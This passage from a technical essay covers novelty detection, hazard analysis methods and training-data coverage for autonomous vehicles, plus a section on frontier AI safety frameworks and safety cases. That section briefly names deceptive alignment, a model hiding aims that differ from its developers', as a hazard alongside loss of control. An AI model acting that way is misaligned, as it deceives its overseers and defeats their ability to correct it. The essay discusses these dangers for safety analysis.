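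The convex case fails for a different reason. If almost all normal inputs lie on the edge of a disc, a detector can safely accept only the region enclosed by its examples. That region touches the edge only at those examples, so the detector rejects nearly all new normal inputs. Requiring the inputs to have a density rules this out, because a thin edge then cannot hold a large share of them.

### Guarantees from unlabelled data

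Another approach is to collect data that already contain some novelties, without knowing which examples are novel. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) had in mind the stream insects, for which biologists can estimate what share of a net's contents belongs to unfamiliar species.

Their method needs a clean set of normal examples, a mixed set, and the share $\alpha$ of novelties in the mixed set. A detector scores both sets. Let $F_0(t)$, $F_m(t)$ and $F_a(t)$ be the shares of normal, mixed and novel inputs with scores up to $t$. The mixed share is a weighted average of the other two, so

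$$F_a(t) = \frac{F_m(t) - (1-\alpha)\,F_0(t)}{\alpha}$$

This is the miss rate at threshold $t$, which engineers can estimate without any labelled novelties. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10%, and 90% of the clean set and 81.5% of the mixed set score below $t$. The miss rate is then (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.9) / 0.1 = 5%, and the false alarm rate is 10%.

With finite data the estimate is uncertain. To keep the miss rate within $\varepsilon$ of its target with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough for each set to have

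$$n > \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{2}$$

With $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ both at 5%, this is about 315,000 examples if 10% of the mixed set is novel, and 35 million if 1% is. If one camera frame in 10,000 shows something novel, as in the previous section's example, the number rises to about 350 billion. One car recording ten frames per second would need about 1,100 years to collect that many, and a fleet of 10,000 cars would need about 40 days. But the theorem requires independent examples, and successive frames are not independent. Somebody would also have to ensure that an equally large clean set contains no novelties.

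The formula is pessimistic about how many examples are needed. Liu and colleagues ran a simulation with 10,000 examples in each set, where 10% of the mixed set was novel. They aimed to catch 98% of novelties and caught 97.5% on average. By the formula, they would have needed about 862,000 examples to guarantee that result. With only 100 examples and 1% novelties, they caught 71%.

The guarantee holds no matter how poor the detector is, but a poor detector raises more false alarms. The false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% across six standard collections. Engineers who don't know $\alpha$ can safely use an overestimate, but this also produces more false alarms. Overestimating $\alpha$ by at most one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by between 1 and 34 points.

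Liu and colleagues also assume that future novelties come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set. One-wheeled boards already on the streets in small numbers satisfy this assumption, but a vehicle that goes on sale next year doesn't, and neither do inputs that an attacker designs to avoid detection.

### When the dynamics change but the readings look normal

Sometimes each measurement stays normal while the relationship between measurements changes. *Surprised by Attention* (Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler, 2026) gives the example of a steering command that looks normal but no longer matches the car's sideways acceleration.

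*Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) reserves the term "unknown unknowns" for changes like this, which alter a system's dynamics but not the distribution of its data. One of its cases, a blocked tube in an insulin pump, is not an unknown unknown in the sense used here, because the fault is familiar.

Suppose a car's steering $s$ varies evenly between −1 and 1, and its sideways acceleration is normally $a = 2s$. A fault reverses the relation to $a = -2s$. The acceleration still varies evenly between −2 and 2, so range checks on the two signals cannot detect the fault. Banerjee and Gupta's method instead estimates the equation that connects the signals, and here its coefficient changes from 2 to −2.

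Paper Notes' *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, a third-party summary of the study, describes the steps. The method divides the recordings into short windows and fits each with a differential equation that has only a few terms. It then compares the coefficients $\omega$ of a new window with those of $N$ normal windows:

$$\rho(\omega) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_i^{\top}\omega$$

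In the steering example, $\rho$ is 2 × 2 = 4 in normal driving and 2 × (−2) = −4 after the fault. The method uses further normal windows to set the range of $\rho$ it accepts, so that a new normal window falls inside that range with at least a chosen probability. This limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about misses.

Six of the eight benchmarks simulate drones, an aircraft and automated insulin delivery. The other two are recordings of blocked tubes in drug delivery and of epileptic seizures. Banerjee and Gupta report that their method beats the earlier ones on all eight. According to the summary, the new method has F1 scores between 91.5% and 96.5% on four of the simulated sets, and the best earlier method between 13.8% and 80.3%. On the real recordings, which are noisier, the new method scores 70% for blocked tubes, against 57.9% for the best earlier method, and 69% for seizures,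 against 33.1%.

Banerjee and Gupta also found that much of the published success of earlier methods came from lenient scoring. Many studies count a whole fault as caught if the detector flags one moment of it, and use the test labels to choose the alarm threshold. Under these rules, a simple method with no training could match or beat the published ones.

In the steering example, the data's distribution stays the same only if each signal is considered separately. The joint distribution changes, because a steering value of 0.5 used to come with an acceleration of 1 and now comes with −1. A detector that models both signals together could therefore also catch the fault. The new method has the advantage of using a known form for the relationship, but it depends on a short equation describing the system well. That is plausible for an insulin pump or a car's steering but not for a street scene.

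### Whether worst-case results matter in practice

The worst cases in these proofs can look contrived. Ordinary classification has a similar worst-case result, the "no free lunch" theorem, but classifiers work well because real data are much more regular than the theorem assumes. Garov and Chaudhuri, who prove a version for novelty detection, suggest that detectors may succeed in practice for a similar reason. The measurements in the previous section partly support this idea. Good detectors easily separate house numbers from photographs of animals, which look very different, but struggle with new classes that resemble known ones. Fang and colleagues say it is an open question whether detecting such close novelties is feasible.

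The comparison with classification is weak, however, because engineers can check a classifier's assumptions on held-out examples, but nobody has examples of a vehicle that doesn't exist yet. Engineers can leave some known classes out of training and use them as stand-ins, but the result is informative only if the real novelty resembles the stand-ins.

Benchmarks can also leave out a whole type of novelty. *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* (2026) examines eight widely used public collections and finds that, in all eight, whenever the relationship between signals changes, at least one signal also departs from its own normal behaviour. Changes in the relationship alone may be rare in reality, or the people who built the collections may not have noticed them. A detector that checks each signal separately could therefore do well on all eight collections and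 still miss the steering fault.

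## Hazard analysis: listing what could go wrong

Engineers can guarantee little about a novelty detector unless they can assume something about its inputs, so it makes sense to think about those inputs before building anything. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the situations a system will encounter and what could go wrong in each. They do most of this before collecting training data, when adding a forgotten kind of road user takes only a new line in a table. An unknown unknown then becomes a known gap, which the team can fill with photographs or simulations, or design around.

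### A lorry on a motorway

Dietterich sets out the order of work for an automated lorry on a motorway. Engineers first define the lorry's purpose and the operational domain in which it will drive. They divide that domain into scenarios, such as a car cutting in from the left, and list the hazards and possible harms in each. Then they estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, decide how much risk society will accept, and choose measures that keep the risk below that level. They write requirements for the lorry's components only after completing these steps.

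The National Academies committee calls the collection of scenarios a scenario catalogue and wants it to cover the whole operational domain, including bad weather and deliberate attacks. Full coverage is realistic for a warehouse robot, but the committee concedes that a car's surroundings are much less predictable. Each scenario leaves many details unspecified, such as another car's speed and colour, which engineers describe separately.

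Dietterich lists four hazards for the cut-in (a front, rear or side collision, and driving off the road) and three harms (death, severe injury and physical damage). In the stricter sense used here, the hazard is the state just before a collision, for example a gap too short for the lorry to stop in. Dietterich's figure for acceptable risk is one death in $10^8$ hours, or more than 11,000 years of non-stop driving. If the engineers allow cut-ins a tenth of that risk and a lorry meets two an hour, at most one cut-in in two billion may end in a death.

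To get there, Dietterich's lorry keeps a minimum following distance, slows down when another vehicle overtakes, and slows down or changes lanes when somebody follows too closely. These measures rely on perception, brakes, steering, brake lights and a fast response, so each of those needs a requirement of its own. The requirements also depend on one another. If both vehicles travel at speed $v$, the lorry responds after a time $t$ and brakes at a rate $a$, and the car ahead brakes at a rate $b$, the lorry needs a gap of

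$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a lorry that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs a gap of about 36 metres behind a vehicle that brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Every extra half second of response time adds 12.5 metres. If a car cuts in 10 metres ahead, the gap is 26 metres too short, so the lorry should start to slow down while the car is still overtaking.

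This works for a car that overtakes and then steers across, but a vehicle that drives alongside the lorry for a while and then slides sideways into its lane gives no such warning. Someone has to think of that scenario before writing a requirement for it, and safety engineers have several methods for thinking of such scenarios.

### Guide words

Hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, comes from the chemical industry. Engineers divide a system into parts and list the parameters that describe each part. They then combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For each combination, experts ask what it could mean and what harm might follow. Here are a few lines for the other road users that an automated car meets:

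| Parameter | Guide word | Possible meaning | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | Reverse | A car backs up along the hard shoulder | The gap closes when the planner expects it to open |
| Direction of travel | Other than | A vehicle moves sideways without turning | It enters the lane without warning |
| Speed of a standing person | More | Somebody stands on a thing that moves as fast as a bicycle | The planner predicts walking pace and leaves too little room |

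The second line describes the sideways car and the third describes the one-wheeled board, even if the team has never heard of either. But the team must list direction of travel as a parameter, and people who assume that cars go where they point may not think to list it.

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, applied the method to computer vision in general. They followed the light from its source through the air to the objects in a scene, then through the lens and the sensor's electronics to the software. They chose 52 parameters along this route and combined them with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. Some combinations had more than one meaning, so the analysis produced 947 entries. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts worked on the analysis over a year.

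The researchers then used the list to check three collections of test images for stereo vision, in which software calculates distances from the pictures of two cameras. Of the 947 entries, 289 were relevant. The experts found 76 of these hazards in KITTI, a collection of street scenes, and 57 and 34 in two collections of indoor scenes. All three collections lacked many of the effects caused by fog and other things in the air, by several light sources acting together, and by the sensor itself. The entries were worth checking because six stereo programs had error rates 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the areas marked as hazardous as in the whole image.

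Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* that analysts often read the same general entry in different ways. They therefore wrote 117 precise entries for stereo vision and searched a larger group of test collections for them. They found usable examples of 48 entries and no examples at all of 50. The missing cases included a cracked lens, dried mud on one of the two cameras, and a cloud of pollen or small leaves over the whole scene. Test collections have grown enormously since 2017 and probably now contain many of these cases. The checklist has also grown, to more than 1,000 entries in Zendel (2023), *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*.

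### Failures of components

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start with the components and ask how each one can fail and what happens to the whole system if it does.

The car's novelty detector can raise an alarm for a familiar vehicle, miss a novel one, or raise the alarm too late. If it misses the sideways car, the classifier passes the label "car" to the planner, which predicts that the vehicle will keep going forwards, and the automated car doesn't brake. Engineers can list this failure without knowing what the novel vehicle will be. Listing it leads them to require that the planner react to a vehicle entering the automated car's lane even if no alarm has sounded.

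Estimating the probability of a listed failure is harder than listing it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The probability that a novelty detector fails to flag a novel input depends on which novel inputs occur, and nobody can sample those in advance.

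FMEA also assumes that an accident begins with a component failure. Leveson and Thomas give several examples of accidents in which no component failed. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect landing, so that the software could then shut down the engines. The sensors produced a false signal as the legs unfolded. This was normal behaviour for the sensors, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

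### Unsafe control actions

Leveson and Thomas recommend system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, for accidents of this kind. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back. For a car this includes the planning software and the brakes, but it can also include a human supervisor and the company's managers. The analysts then go through every control action and ask how it could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, distinguishes four ways, which look like this for braking:

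| What the planner does | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Doesn't brake | A car in the next lane slides into the automated car's path |
| Brakes | A car slides away from the road into a parking space, and a lorry is close behind |
| Brakes too early or too late | The planner waits until the sliding car has crossed the lane marking |
| Stops braking too soon or brakes for too long | The sliding car pauses halfway, and the planner treats the lane as free |

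Finally, the analysts look for reasons each unsafe action might occur. Thomas points out that a controller chooses its actions using a model of the process it controls, and that accidents often occur when this model is wrong. The planner's model contains only vehicles that move in the direction they face. If the requirements don't cover sideways movement, the camera, the classifier, the planner and the brakes can all meet their requirements while the car drives into the other vehicle.

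Leveson and Thomas argue that STPA can find everything the older methods find and more. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, so this is hardly a neutral comparison. The sideways car shows that the methods overlap. Applying the guide word "other than" to direction of travel leads to it at once, whereas in STPA somebody has to ask why the planner's prediction might be wrong and then think of this answer.

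### Known and unknown scenarios in the car standards

Car makers have an international standard for hazards that arise without a fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers insufficient specifications, such as one that omits sideways movement, and insufficient performance, such as a classifier that misses pedestrians in the rain. A different series, ISO 26262, covers broken components.

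ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A car overtakes and stays in its lane | A car cuts in 10 metres ahead |
| Unknown | A new car looks odd but drives like any other | A vehicle slides sideways, and nobody on the team has heard of such vehicles |

The aim is to make both hazardous areas small. Engineers can deal with a known hazardous scenario by changing the system, restricting where it may drive or handing control to a person. They first have to discover an unknown one through analysis or testing, which moves it up to the known row. The standard has separate clauses for evaluating the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios.

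Engineers can't measure the unknown areas directly, because a scenario becomes known once someone identifies it. An unfamiliar scenario can also be harmless, so a novelty alarm doesn't always indicate a hazard.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies this kind of work to AI components, mainly machine learning. It describes properties of an AI system that a car maker can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. According to ISO's summary of the draft, it covers how to derive safety requirements, whether the data are good and complete enough, how the system's architecture can limit failures, and what tests and evidence a maker needs. It doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

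According to DIN, the German standards body, work on a second edition of ISO 21448 began in October 2025. The ISO project had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised" in February 2026.

### What the list leaves out

A hazard list contains only hazards that the analysts can think of. Guide words help them think of more, but the analysts still have to choose the parameters and recognise which deviations are dangerous. *CV-HAZOP* gives the example of light with a higher average frequency than expected, which might lead an analyst to consider an asphalt coating that reflects ultraviolet light. The analyst would probably call the coating harmless, though, unless somebody on the team knew that it was slippery when wet.

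Many accidents also require two unusual things to happen at once. The 884 combinations in *CV-HAZOP* mostly describe one deviation each, and they form about 390,000 pairs. At the pace of the original analysis, nine experts would need roughly 440 years to review them all. Teams can skip most pairs as irrelevant, but they then have to guess which ones matter.

Having several teams list hazards separately gives a partial check on completeness. The National Academies committee suggests separate teams for requirements as a whole, and considers good agreement between them an important sign that the requirements are valid. For hazards, the overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many both teams missed. Suppose one team lists 80 hazards, another lists 60, and 48 are on both lists. The second team has found 60% of the first team's hazards. If its 60 hazards are also 60% of all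 hazards, there are 100 in total. The two lists together contain 92, so about eight are missing.

That estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. But engineers in the same industry drive similar cars and read the same accident reports, so they agree on the obvious hazards and miss the same strange ones. The true number of missing hazards is therefore probably higher. If nobody on either team has heard of the one-wheeled board, their lists can match perfectly and still omit it. Including people with different experience, such as a cyclist, a paramedic and someone who repairs roads, probably helps.

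### Robust yet fragile designs

Designing a system against a list of hazards can make it more vulnerable to hazards that aren't on the list. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle studied this problem around 2000 and called such systems "robust, yet fragile". Forest fires were one of their main examples, and a small calculation can show the effect.

Suppose a forest has 60 trees in the west and 60 in the east, and the forester can build enough firebreaks to divide it into eight patches. A fire destroys the patch it starts in. Nine fires in ten start in the west, so the forester makes six patches of 10 trees there and two patches of 30 in the east. The average fire then destroys 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 trees. With four patches on each side, it would destroy 15. If the weather changes so that nine fires in ten start in the east, the average loss with the forester's layout rises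 to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 trees, while the loss with equal patches stays at 15.

A safety feature can itself cause an accident. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose software prevented pilots from switching on the thrust reversers in flight, when they are dangerous. The software detected landing from signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed. On a very wet runway the wheels skidded over the water, so the software kept the reversers locked and the aircraft ran off the end.

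The makers of the automated lorry could make the same mistake. If tests show that it handles every cut-in in the catalogue, they may let it follow other vehicles more closely to save fuel. The lorry then has less room to stop if a vehicle slides sideways in front of it. Like the evenly spaced firebreaks, a wide gap around everything that can move is slightly less efficient on every journey, but it also helps with vehicles that nobody has listed. Safeguards that act while the lorry is driving can provide some of this general protection.

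### Hazard lists for general-purpose AI

Hazard analysis begins with an operational domain, and a general-purpose AI model hardly has one. People use the same model to write software, ask about symptoms and operate other programs, so its developer can't divide its use into scenarios as a lorry maker can with motorway driving. Most developers instead choose a few types of catastrophe in advance.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews the policies in which 12 companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Nine of the companies monitor two to four types of risk, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. None of the 12 commits to a process for identifying new types, and all scored between 0% and 10% on that criterion. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming,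 in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour, may reveal new risks. NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks", but no company describes how it would search for risks outside its existing categories.

The companies may do more than they promise. Stelling and colleagues scored only the written policies, and they mention that Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022. They also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Still, when a release date approaches, a company can easily drop a search that no policy requires.

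Several of these policies refer to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the safety cases proposed for advanced AI mostly start too late. Researchers test a finished model for dangerous capabilities and argue from the results that the company can release it. In aviation, engineers reduce the chance of harm through decisions they make throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to do the same and to keep a hazard log, a running record of hazards and what the developer is doing about each.

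Feakins and colleagues also question which hazards get onto the list. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. The lorry's engineers would list the bad goal first and rate its severity afterwards, and so would also notice the smaller accidents that might precede a catastrophe.

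The example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* covers only two dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developers'. AI researchers had worried about both for years, so the example is a good guide to handling known dangers but gives little help with finding new ones. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should identify.

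Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite him and reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development, and that writing a document only to confirm a decision misuses the method.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that a coherent safety case may now exist without anyone understanding the system it describes. Writing a good one used to be evidence of that understanding, but companies are now in a hurry and AI can write much of the text. The same could happen to a HAZOP table. A language model can fill one in quickly and may well suggest hazards that the experts forgot, but the experts then no longer have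 to think through each combination themselves.

Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write down what they understand about the system, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter. They tried this on an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and the exercise led to changes in the system and its safety case. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them.

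## Describing how inputs vary and measuring what the data cover

Engineers can specify that a lorry's brakes must slow it by 5 metres per second every second, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for which patterns of pixels are pedestrians. A self-driving vehicle instead uses whatever rule its network learns from labelled examples. The National Academies committee therefore treats the training examples as the specification of a learned component.

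A specification made of example images is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible image. Engineers rely on the network to correctly handle cases that fall between the examples. If it recognises pedestrians in light and heavy rain, it should also recognise them in moderate rain.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this assumption precise for software agents that learn from recorded data. If every new task lies within a distance $r$ of some training task, the error on new tasks is at most

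$$\varepsilon_{\text{train}} + 2Lr$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the error on the training tasks, and $L$ limits how quickly behaviour can change from one task to a nearby one. Suppose a network makes errors on 1% of the vehicles in its training data, $L$ is 2 percentage points per metre of vehicle length, and every new vehicle is within half a metre in length of one in the training data. The error on new vehicles is then at most 1 + 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 3%.

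The result depends on how engineers measure distance. If they use only length and height, the car that slides sideways is at distance zero from an ordinary car, and the formula gives 1%. But the two cars need different treatment, so the assumption behind the formula is false.

The committee wants engineers to specify both the amount of training data and its "dimensions of variability", the ways in which the data must vary, such as the height, width, colour and speed of other vehicles. These dimensions are especially important for a novelty detector because engineers who obtain pictures of a new vehicle will usually want to train the classifier on them, and the vehicle is then no longer novel. Engineers can still vary familiar inputs in many ways, which makes the network more likely to learn features for those differences.

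### Starting from the operational domain or from the data

In top-down analysis, engineers start with the operational domain and list what can vary in it. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) uses a model with six layers: the road, the structures beside it, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. Its designers work out which scenarios they need, check which ones existing datasets contain, and plan recordings of the rest. A list made this way can include conditions that nobody has recorded, just as a team whose data all come from Singapore can still list snow.

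A list of the ways inputs vary can also omit something basic, such as the vehicle that carries the sensors. The six-layer model mostly describes the outside world and leaves the vehicle out, so *Towards Safer Cities* uses an extended version. The paper warns that networks trained on data from passenger cars may work less well when the sensors have a different viewpoint.

Experts find it harder still to describe how parameters depend on one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on weather and visibility. They consider some of these relationships almost impossible to define beforehand.

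In bottom-up analysis, engineers look for such patterns in data they have already collected. A common tool is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Suppose a dataset records each vehicle's length, height and sideways speed, and the sideways speed is always 0. Engineers rescale length and height so that each has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The first direction is then overall size, which accounts for 90% of the variation. Height relative to length accounts for the other 10%, and sideways speed accounts for none.

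On images, the same analysis might reveal a dimension that nobody listed, such as glare from wet roads, but it can't reveal one that never varied. However, if an engineer notices that sideways speed is always 0, someone who knows about vehicles may be able to say whether a vehicle could ever move sideways. The National Academies committee wants engineers to combine the two kinds of analysis in this way. It regards principal component analysis as only a start, and asks for tools that describe variation at every level from raw signals to the meaning of a scene.

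Christensen and colleagues go further and build a description of the whole operational domain from recordings. Each recorded condition $x_i$ gets a function $\alpha_i$ that equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 further away. They combine these functions into one score:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

For example, if a condition is near two recorded ones that give it values of 0.6 and 0.5, its score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Conditions that score above a threshold belong to the domain. This method can capture a complicated relationship between weather and landing speed without anyone having to specify it, but it excludes legitimate conditions that are far from all the recorded ones.

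Engineers can also compare datasets. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes traffic scenes as graphs and counts how often patterns occur. In one pattern, four road users meet at an intersection and a vehicle pulls out of its lane. This pattern appears in 8.2% of the scenes in Argoverse, a dataset of real recordings, but in only 0.3% of the simulated scenes. The comparison can't reveal patterns that are missing from both datasets.

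Engineers can also look for groups of inputs with high error rates to find combinations of conditions that need attention. For example, a network might miss 2% of pedestrians overall but 9% of those with umbrellas at dusk. Software can search for such groups automatically, but people may not be able to say what the images in a group have in common. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) therefore limits the search to dimensions that people have defined in advance, in line with the operational domain. This makes the results easier to act on, but the search can't find a weakness along a dimension missing from the list.

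### Combinatorial coverage

Once engineers have a list of dimensions, they can measure how much of it the data cover. Suppose they describe each image by ten dimensions, such as weather, light, road type, and the size and colour of the nearest vehicle. Each dimension has four values, so weather might be dry, rain, fog or snow. There are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible combinations, too many to collect one by one.

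Combinatorial coverage asks for less. Engineers choose a small number $t$ and count the combinations of $t$ values that appear in the data:

$$\text{coverage}_t = \frac{\text{combinations of } t \text{ values in the data}}{\text{possible combinations of } t \text{ values}}$$

When $t$ is 2, ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. A single image shows 45 of these combinations, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover all 720. For triples, the total is 7,680.

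The method comes from software testing, where many faults, like many accidents, occur only when two or three conditions coincide. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a camera that failed to recognise a white lorry against its background. The training data may contain many white lorries and many such backgrounds, but never the two together. Such gaps are likely when the values are rare. If one image in 100 shows fog and, independently, one in 100 shows a horse, only about one in 10,000 shows a horse in fog.

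*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) also compares two datasets by measuring what share of the combinations in one is missing from the other. If recordings from a new city contain 700 of the pairs and 35 of these are absent from the training data, the result is 5%. The engineers can then concentrate on those 35.

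Now suppose the training data contain all 720 pairs, so the reported coverage is 100%. The engineers have not listed whether a vehicle moves forwards, backwards, sideways or diagonally relative to the direction it faces. Adding this eleventh factor brings the total to 880 pairs. If every vehicle in the data moves forwards, the data contain only 40 of the 160 new pairs, and coverage is 760 out of 880, or 86%. The 120 missing pairs include every one that involves sideways movement. The engineers cannot see this from the original figure, which stays at 100% however many factors they have forgotten.

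A network can learn the factors from data, which avoids the need for a handwritten list. *ADEPT* (2026), a collection of tools for judging test data, includes a method that compresses images into a few learned factors and then measures their combinatorial coverage. This may pick up variation that people overlooked, but the learned factors can omit sideways movement too if no vehicle in the images moved that way.

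Coverage also counts a pair as present after a single appearance, which may be too few for a network to learn from. In ordinary software, one test is often enough to expose a fault, because the same inputs produce the same failure every time. But a network learns from repetition, so one image of a horse in fog among a million may hardly change it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore measure how often each combination occurs. In a pilot study on one dataset with several older learning methods, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding data did not always remove the effect. Engineers therefore can't assume that equal numbers of every combination are best.

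### Whether coverage predicts performance

Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, tested coverage on a network that plans a car's path. They trained it on recordings from Singapore and tested it on recordings from Boston. To describe each scene, they used nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or having a vehicle ahead. If the same set of patterns occurs $c$ times in the training data, and $n$ occurrences count as enough, the scene's competence score is

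$$\frac{\min(n, c)}{n} \times (1 - \text{complexity})$$

Complexity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the variety of things in the scene, the obstacles and the other road users. With $n$ = 2,000, a scene that occurs 500 times and has a complexity of 0.2 scores 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

Scenes with higher scores had smaller errors, but the correlations were only between −0.087 and −0.103, so the score accounts for about 1% of the variation in the errors. The share of badly wrong paths rose from the lowest scores to the middle ones, then fell. Braat and colleagues note that a planner can still get an unfamiliar scene right, for instance by staying still behind a stationary vehicle. They also suspect that their description leaves out things that matter. One likely omission is the side of the road that traffic uses, which is the left in Singapore and the right in Boston. None of the nine patterns includes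 it, so an intersection in Boston can count as well covered by intersections in Singapore.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found a much stronger effect in a more controlled experiment, reported in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They trained networks on simple images labelled with two factors, such as colour and shape. Each colour and each shape appeared in training, but some combinations did not. When the training data included fewer than about 10% of the combinations, the networks did no better than guessing on the others. With 25% to 75% included, accuracy on the unseen combinations reached 60% to 80%, and with more than 75% it passed 90% on most of the datasets. In a separate test, they used up to four times as many images of the same few combinations, but accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones.

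The networks that had seen many combinations tended to represent an image as the sum of a colour part and a shape part. The representation of a blue lorry then equals that of a blue car, minus that of a red car, plus that of a red lorry. Uselis and colleagues prove that when a representation has exactly this structure, and the parts are independent enough, two combinations per value are sufficient. With 50 colours and 50 shapes, that means 100 combinations out of 2,500. Foundation models such as DINOv2 only partly have this structure. They did better than networks trained from scratch, but also improved with more combinations.

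The two studies differ most in how well the researchers knew the factors. Uselis and colleagues chose and controlled the two factors, whereas street scenes differ in many ways that nine patterns can't describe. The usefulness of coverage therefore seems to depend on whether the list contains the factors that matter. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) likewise notes that it depends heavily on the dataset.

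### How much data each scenario needs

Coverage doesn't tell engineers how many examples of each condition to collect. For that, the National Academies committee recommends a trial: collect some data, train on increasing amounts of it and plot a learning curve. Error often falls in a regular way as the number of examples $n$ grows, roughly as

$$E(n) = a\,n^{-b}$$

Suppose a network misjudges 8% of cut-ins after training on 1,000 examples and 4% after 4,000. Then $b$ is 0.5, and reaching 1% should take about 64,000 examples. If $b$ were 0.25, going from 8% to 1% would take about 4 million. It may then be cheaper to tolerate more errors and add a radar that catches some of them.

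Each scenario needs its own curve and target, because some errors do more harm than others and a combined curve can hide a high error rate in a rare scenario. If 1% of images come from a scenario with a 30% error rate and the rest have an error rate of 1%, the overall error rate is 1.3%.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) measured how much the mixture of training cases matters for small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. One of the three concepts studied seemed to need far more training examples than the other two, with a gap of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. The gap shrank to 0.21 when all the training examples were of the same kind as the test cases. About 79% of the gap therefore came from having too few examples of the right kind, and the rest came from the concept being harder to learn.

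A flat curve can also mislead when there are few data. *AmbiModBench* (2026), a test of models that predict how cells respond to changes in their genes, compares a model with a simple average of the training data. With 10% of the training set, the model's advantage was 0.01 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. It rose to 1.33 points at the next step and eventually to 2.38. Someone who stopped at 10% might have concluded that more data would not help.

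The committee suggests plotting a learning curve for the novelty detector too. Engineers can do this by training the detector on more and more known novelties and testing it on others they have held back. The curve is informative only if future novelties resemble the ones used in the test.

### What regulators ask for

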